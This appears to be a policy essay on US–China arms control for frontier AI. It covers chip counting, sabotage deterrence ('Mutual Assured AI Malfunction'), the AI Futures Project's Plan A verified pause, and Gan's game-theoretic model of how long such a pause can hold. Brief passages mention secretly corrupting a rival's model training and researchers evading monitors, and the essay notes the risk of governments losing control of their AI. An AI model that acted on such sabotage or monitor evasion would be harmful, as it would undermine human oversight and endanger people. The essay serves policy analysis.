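The main fear is that AI could start to improve itself. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine a laboratory running 10,000 copies of an AI system that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. If this made overall progress even ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. The result might be *superintelligence*, AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. If only one state had it, that state could speed up all its weapons research at once. It might learn to find a rival's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or to shoot down any missiles that survived a first strike, leaving the rival unable to retaliate.

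Others doubt that any lead in AI could achieve this. In the collection from Perry World House and RAND, the political scientist James Fearon argues that nobody could rehearse a disarming strike against a real enemy. The defender could also use decoys, move its forces at random or keep its systems off computer networks. Even a state with an enormous economic and conventional lead could not safely invade a rival with nuclear weapons. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) also think it is unclear whether a decisive advantage is possible.

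Fearon's argument seems strong, but governments can act on technically mistaken fears, as the missile gap showed and Karl Mueller points out in the same collection.

### Counting chips

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting". Tests of what a model can do are also imprecise and often wrong. The chips that train AI models are much easier to count. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, and that relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025).

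Inspectors could begin by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests. New chips could also help confirm their location by answering a signal from a trusted computer, because the delay limits how far away they can be. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the signal goes out and back within a millisecond, the chip is at most 150 kilometres away.

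*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks that governments could introduce in about a year to verify where AI chips are, who is using them and for what. The checks are meant for American export controls, but Avellar and Grunewald think they could also help monitor an international agreement.

Smuggled chips are harder to find. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for less than half of the median estimate.

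Chip counts are most useful before a dangerous model exists. Barnett notes that a trained model can run on only a few chips, and that the largest openly available models fit in about a terabyte of storage. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted. For a similar reason, a limit on the hydrogen bomb had to come before the first successful test.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

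Hendrycks and colleagues think that rivals can restrain each other without a treaty. If one state seemed about to achieve dominance through AI, others would disable its project. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after mutual assured destruction. A rival could start with espionage, then secretly corrupt a model's training. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply with computer viruses or, as a last resort, bomb it. Governments that expected this would not try for dominance. In terms of the prisoner's dilemma, the threat lowers the payoff from arming while the other side holds back. If that payoff falls below the payoff from joint restraint, each side does better by holding back as long as the other does.

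The threat works only while data centres remain vulnerable to attack. A data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to build any, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972. They also recommend that states build large data centres far from cities and make clear in advance how they would escalate.

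States that relied on the threat of sabotage to deter each other would need much of the information that a treaty would require, but would have no agreed way to get it. Each would have to know where its rival's most dangerous project was, how close it was to success and how to stop it. Each would also have to tell that project apart from a data centre serving ordinary customers. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using the threat of attack to demand inspections, perhaps by AI systems that examine the code and report only whether it complies.

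A state that wrongly concluded its rival was near a breakthrough might attack a nuclear power over a harmless project. If it noticed a real breakthrough too late, the rival would already have copies of the model elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which gives cover to secret sabotage. But sabotage won't deter a government that mistakes it for a software fault, and a government that wrongly suspects sabotage may retaliate against a rival that did nothing.

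Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop apparently harmless activity by a nuclear-armed rival, and they are unsure whether cyberattacks alone would stop it. They don't rule out an attack, since the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The threat of attack may therefore fail to deter a determined government and still lead to war by mistake.

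### A promise not to threaten other states' survival

Patell and Guest propose that the United States commit itself never to use powerful AI to threaten another state's survival, even if it could easily do so. The aim is to make rivals less likely to start a preventive war. The commitment would restrict how the United States uses AI without limiting AI itself, whereas most of the restraint in the earlier cases concerned acquiring a capability. Patell and Guest claim only that the proposal deserves comparison with other ways to avoid a preventive war, not that it is the best one.

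China would have to judge what a future American government would want once nobody could stop it, and counting chips would not help. Patell and Guest describe two reasons why ordinary promises might fail. The first is the *power shift problem*. Breaking a public promise damages a government's reputation, but a state about to dominate the world might consider that damage minor, so an aggressive government could behave well until it had the advantage. The second is the *type shift problem*, in which intentions change, either because new leaders take office or because the same leaders want more once they can get it.

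A commitment not to attack would be more convincing if it made an attack difficult or impossible. Patell and Guest call such measures *foreclosure guarantees*. The options that might work best depend partly on technology that doesn't exist. More practical steps include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI models should behave.

Weak promises could still help, because a rival's fear depends on several uncertain steps. Suppose Chinese officials see a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 50% chance that it would then use that advantage to destroy their state. The overall chance of destruction is 12.5%. If American commitments reduced the last chance to 20%, the overall chance would fall to 5%, which might be low enough to make a preventive war look like the greater risk.

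If China trusted the promise and a later American government broke it, China could lose its independence. If China distrusted a sincere promise, it might start a war that neither side wanted. The Pentagon's published strategy for dominance in military AI makes such a promise harder to believe.

### Plan A: a verified pause

The most detailed proposal is Plan A, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. The group's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group wants the United States and China to agree on a "verified slowdown". In the scenario, the two countries agree in 2029 and let AI improve gradually. They pause in 2035, when AI is at about the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040 after using the time to make AI safer.

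*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, explains the checks. The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because few companies design them and few factories make them. They then trace existing chips by checking sales records and looking for large data centres, which are hard to hide. Finally, they move the chips to licensed data centres, where the other side's auditors can check the monitoring equipment. Buyers must also register, accept inspections and get permission to resell, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

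The group estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. It calculates that China would still need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, even if it hid the rest and used them to build the most dangerous military AI it could. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* gives as one reason that a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. The project's researchers would also find it hard to use the expert-level models that the deal allows without the monitors noticing.

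For Plan A to work, each side must know where nearly all of the other's chips are and how they are being used. A small error would do little harm if the group's calculation is right. Even 1.6 million smuggled chips would be less than 1% of the roughly 200 million in the scenario by 2029, though they would be a larger share of China's own. But with several times as many hidden chips, or a much more efficient way to train models, a country that cheated could overtake its rival while the auditors reported no violations.

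Much of the monitoring technology doesn't exist yet. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that it could be ready in one to two years. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman replies that, by the project's own assessment, core work on inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is not on track. Friedman adds that verification can't give a state a reason to keep complying as technology, leaders and relative power change. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how to make computing visible but includes no procedures for making decisions.

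The lack of procedures matters because Plan A also relies on the threat of sabotage to deter violations. Each side's newest computers are where the other can reach them, so a state that breaks the deal risks losing them. If the two governments disagreed about ambiguous evidence, either could resort to sabotage, which is dangerous, and they would have no agreed way to settle the dispute first.

### How long a pause could last

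In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examines how long an agreement like Plan A could hold. Gan models a leading country and a follower six months behind. In the model, if the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, not six, because 81% of its progress at first comes from learning what the leader has already discovered, and there is less left to learn as the gap closes. The leader could therefore pause alone for up to a year without losing its lead, but a longer pause would require an agreement.

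Both countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Gan assigns a value of 1 to survival and 4 to control over the future. The two countries share control equally unless only one advances. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

| What happens | Payoff to a country |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 |
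| It advances and the other does not respond | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

If a country is caught advancing in time, the other restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. As in the detection game of the first section, cheating doesn't pay when

2.5 ≥ 3.2(1 − *d*) + 1.0*d*, that is, when *d* ≥ 0.32,

where *d* is again the chance of detection in time. With monitoring of intensity *m* and a response window of *w* months,

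*d* = 1 − e^(−*mw*).

Reaching 0.32 requires *mw* to be at least 0.383, so a shorter window needs more monitoring. Each side gains 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 from the agreement, and monitoring subtracts 27*m* from that gain, so neither side will accept *m* above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. The window must therefore be at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

The window shrinks because computing power keeps growing during the pause. Gan assumes it doubles every six months. The gap in AI capability stays the same, but a secret programme that starts later has more chips and closes the gap in less time.

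| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

Catch-up time reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, the burden of deterring a secret advance exceeds what either side gains, and both would refuse to bear it.

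This is a modest standard of safety, because with a 32% chance of detection, a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. Even if both sides spent their whole gain on monitoring at the start, they would have only a 49% chance of catching a breakout in time. To reach 90%, each would have to spend about 5.2, more than three times what the agreement is worth.

Changing the conditions moves the date a good deal.

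| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Both sides do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |

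With monitoring at half the cost, the limit of 31.8 months reflects Gan's assumption of a three-year pause rather than a limit of the agreement itself. By then, a cheat could no longer catch up before the leader restarted on schedule. Matched safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe while both sides pause from 10% to 6.8%, which raises the payoff of the agreement from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes cheating less tempting and lets both sides afford more monitoring.

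Plan A's pause would last five years. An agreement could try to gain more time by slowing the growth of computing power. Gan's example puts no limit on that growth, but Plan A might be able to slow it through its control of the chip supply.

### What the dates depend on

Most of the inputs are assumptions. Gan writes that there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control, and the monitoring cost and the risks in the game are also illustrative. The follower's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgements. Gan fixes the leader's breakout time at 12 months. If that time shrinks as computing power grows, the agreement may hold only until month 12.4.

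The results depend even more on the estimated risk of catastrophe. In a separate simulation based on the AI Futures Project's estimates, a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the game uses that figure, a leader that caught its rival cheating would at first rather keep waiting than risk a race. Its threat to restart would not be credible until month 6.1, and the agreement could hold only until month 10.4.

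The simulation also estimates a 7% chance of catastrophe under a two-year joint pause, assuming that the first country to finish ends the danger from both countries' AI. Without that assumption, the chance is 79% with the pause and 99% with a race.

Gan's 12 months and Plan A's decade measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Gan treats being overtaken as a defeat in itself, even though in the same model a paused leader overtaken by a follower that cheats from the first day still reaches the final milestone first after restarting on schedule. Plan A's hidden project has to go on to gain a decisive advantage, which takes much longer. Nobody knows which kind of lead is dangerous, though negotiators would need to.

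The exact dates are therefore unreliable. The finding that a visible lead can stay constant while the time to respond shrinks is more reliable, provided that computing power keeps growing. A government that watched only the gap between the best American and Chinese models would not notice that it had less time to respond.

The model also leaves out what inspection reveals to a rival, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. Its monitoring cost covers only resources. If each side lost another 0.5 from the secrets inspectors learned, whether or not it complied, it would have 1.0 left to spend on monitoring, and the critical window would rise to 10.3 months. Based on the table, the agreement would then last just under six months instead of almost nineteen.

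### Secrets in the data centre

Similar concerns helped block a full nuclear test ban. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from a seismologist. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that most needed inspectors.

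Auditors checking an AI training run might want to know how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. The same information could also reveal how fast a state can mobilise its computing power and which sites are used for national security work. Better AI can extract more secrets from the same records, including records that a rival stored years earlier. A worried government may then hand over less, which leaves more doubt about its compliance and gives opponents of the agreement a reason to demand more access.

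Daley recommends monitoring that reveals only whether a state is complying and lets that state check what information the monitors kept. The sensor at the missile plant gate under the INF Treaty did something similar. It is still unknown whether this would work for AI against a hostile state. Daley also considers a more modest bargain in which the two countries would declare and monitor large training runs without capping what AI can do. This would reduce surprises, but only if a warning came before the model was trained and copied.

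### Can anyone count and cap a general technology?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject such limits outright in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy in July 2026. They argue that AI is a general industrial capability, unsuited to the "count-and-cap" methods of arms control. The same model can write a legal brief or help design proteins, and an inspector would see no change in the inventory when its use changed. They also expect China to cheat while American law holds American companies to the agreement. They want the United States to deny its rivals chips, factory equipment and cloud computing, and to develop AI as fast as possible.

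A chip count doesn't show what a model is for. A limit on large training runs avoids part of this problem because it would apply to civilian models as well as military ones. But both countries would then also give up civilian benefits.

Dodge and Hochberg's policy of denying China chips undermines their claim that computing power is not open to inspections or ceilings, because the policy requires knowing where chips go. They complain that nobody polices this rigorously today. Better tracking would help enforce either export controls or limits on computing power, but export controls don't require China's consent or inspectors in its military data centres. Export controls may lose force with time. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that put the half-life of the West's control over these inputs at five to ten years.

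The Soviet biological weapons programme lends some support to the warning about cheating. For large data centres, the 1972 limits on missile launchers are a closer parallel, though hidden chips and small laboratories are more like the biological case.

### Would the leader settle for a tie?

Some Cold War agreements worked partly because both sides accepted rough parity. Daley warns that this might not happen in a race for AI, because a country that expected a lasting monopoly would have no reason to accept parity. In the first section's detection game, a more decisive weapon also required a higher chance of detection. Gan's results also give Daley's warning some support. If the leader would gain 60% of control in a race instead of half, the follower has less to gain from cooperating, and the agreement can hold only until month 2.9.

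One argument for limits is that no state can count on a lasting monopoly on frontier AI. Fearon doubts that a state could overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent, and a rival might steal the technology. *Introducing Plan A* suggests that China, which is behind, might welcome enforced parity, but the United States is harder to persuade.

The leading state's best reason to stop is that it might lose control of its own AI. Rendall and colleagues consider this the new danger in an AI race, since it threatens the winner as much as the loser. If leaders in both countries believed the danger was large, their situation would resemble an assurance game. But if American leaders thought the risk was small and victory likely, they would not stop, however good the inspections were. In AI 2027, the president refuses a pause for roughly that reason.

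Hendrycks and colleagues argue that militaries want exactly the abilities that would trigger a pause, and that each side would continue in secret if nobody could verify it. This is a good argument against an unverified pause, but it doesn't apply in the same way to Plan A, which is mostly about verification.

### Building the monitoring first

Governments that don't want a pause today may want one later, and Barnett argues that they could lose the option before they decide. Chips are spreading to more countries, and researchers keep finding ways to train models across small, separate clusters. The computing power needed to reach a given ability also falls each year, by estimates that range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60. Training that needs 100,000 chips today could be done in the same time with 1,000 chips in about four years at the slowest rate, or in just over one year at the fastest.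 Monitors can find a data centre with 100,000 chips much more easily than a room with 1,000.

Barnett therefore recommends that governments now start tracking chips, keep chip production concentrated, develop monitoring devices and exchange information with rivals. These measures would not stop AI development. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to recognise a model that could build dangerous successors, so a government that waited for clear evidence might wait too long. Barnett finds some encouragement in the START inspections, which Washington and Moscow accepted despite deep distrust.

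The case for preparing early is persuasive mainly because most of the work would be useful under several policies. Chip tracking helps with export controls, and better monitoring could also reduce the risk that a state sabotages the wrong project. In Gan's model, halving the cost of monitoring adds more time than any other change in the table.

Barnett wants American export controls to keep chip production concentrated by stopping chip-making equipment from spreading, but the controls also give China a strong reason to build an industry that foreigners can't monitor or cut off. They could therefore make a future agreement harder to reach, even though they are meant to keep one possible. Offering China a share in the monitoring, as Plan A does, might reduce its suspicion.

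### The four questions

Each side hoped for military and economic dominance, or at least feared that the other would achieve it. Both might also lose control of the AI they built.

Satellites and sales records could reveal most large data centres, but only auditors or special devices could show what the chips were computing, and no monitoring could show what a government would do with a decisive lead.

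In Gan's example, the follower needs 12 months to catch up at the start of a pause and 5.74 months two years into it. In Plan A, a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

Researchers outside government did most of the planning for limits on frontier AI, sometimes with AI's help. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, and Claude largely wrote the part of Dodge and Hochberg's article that calls AI arms control a category error.
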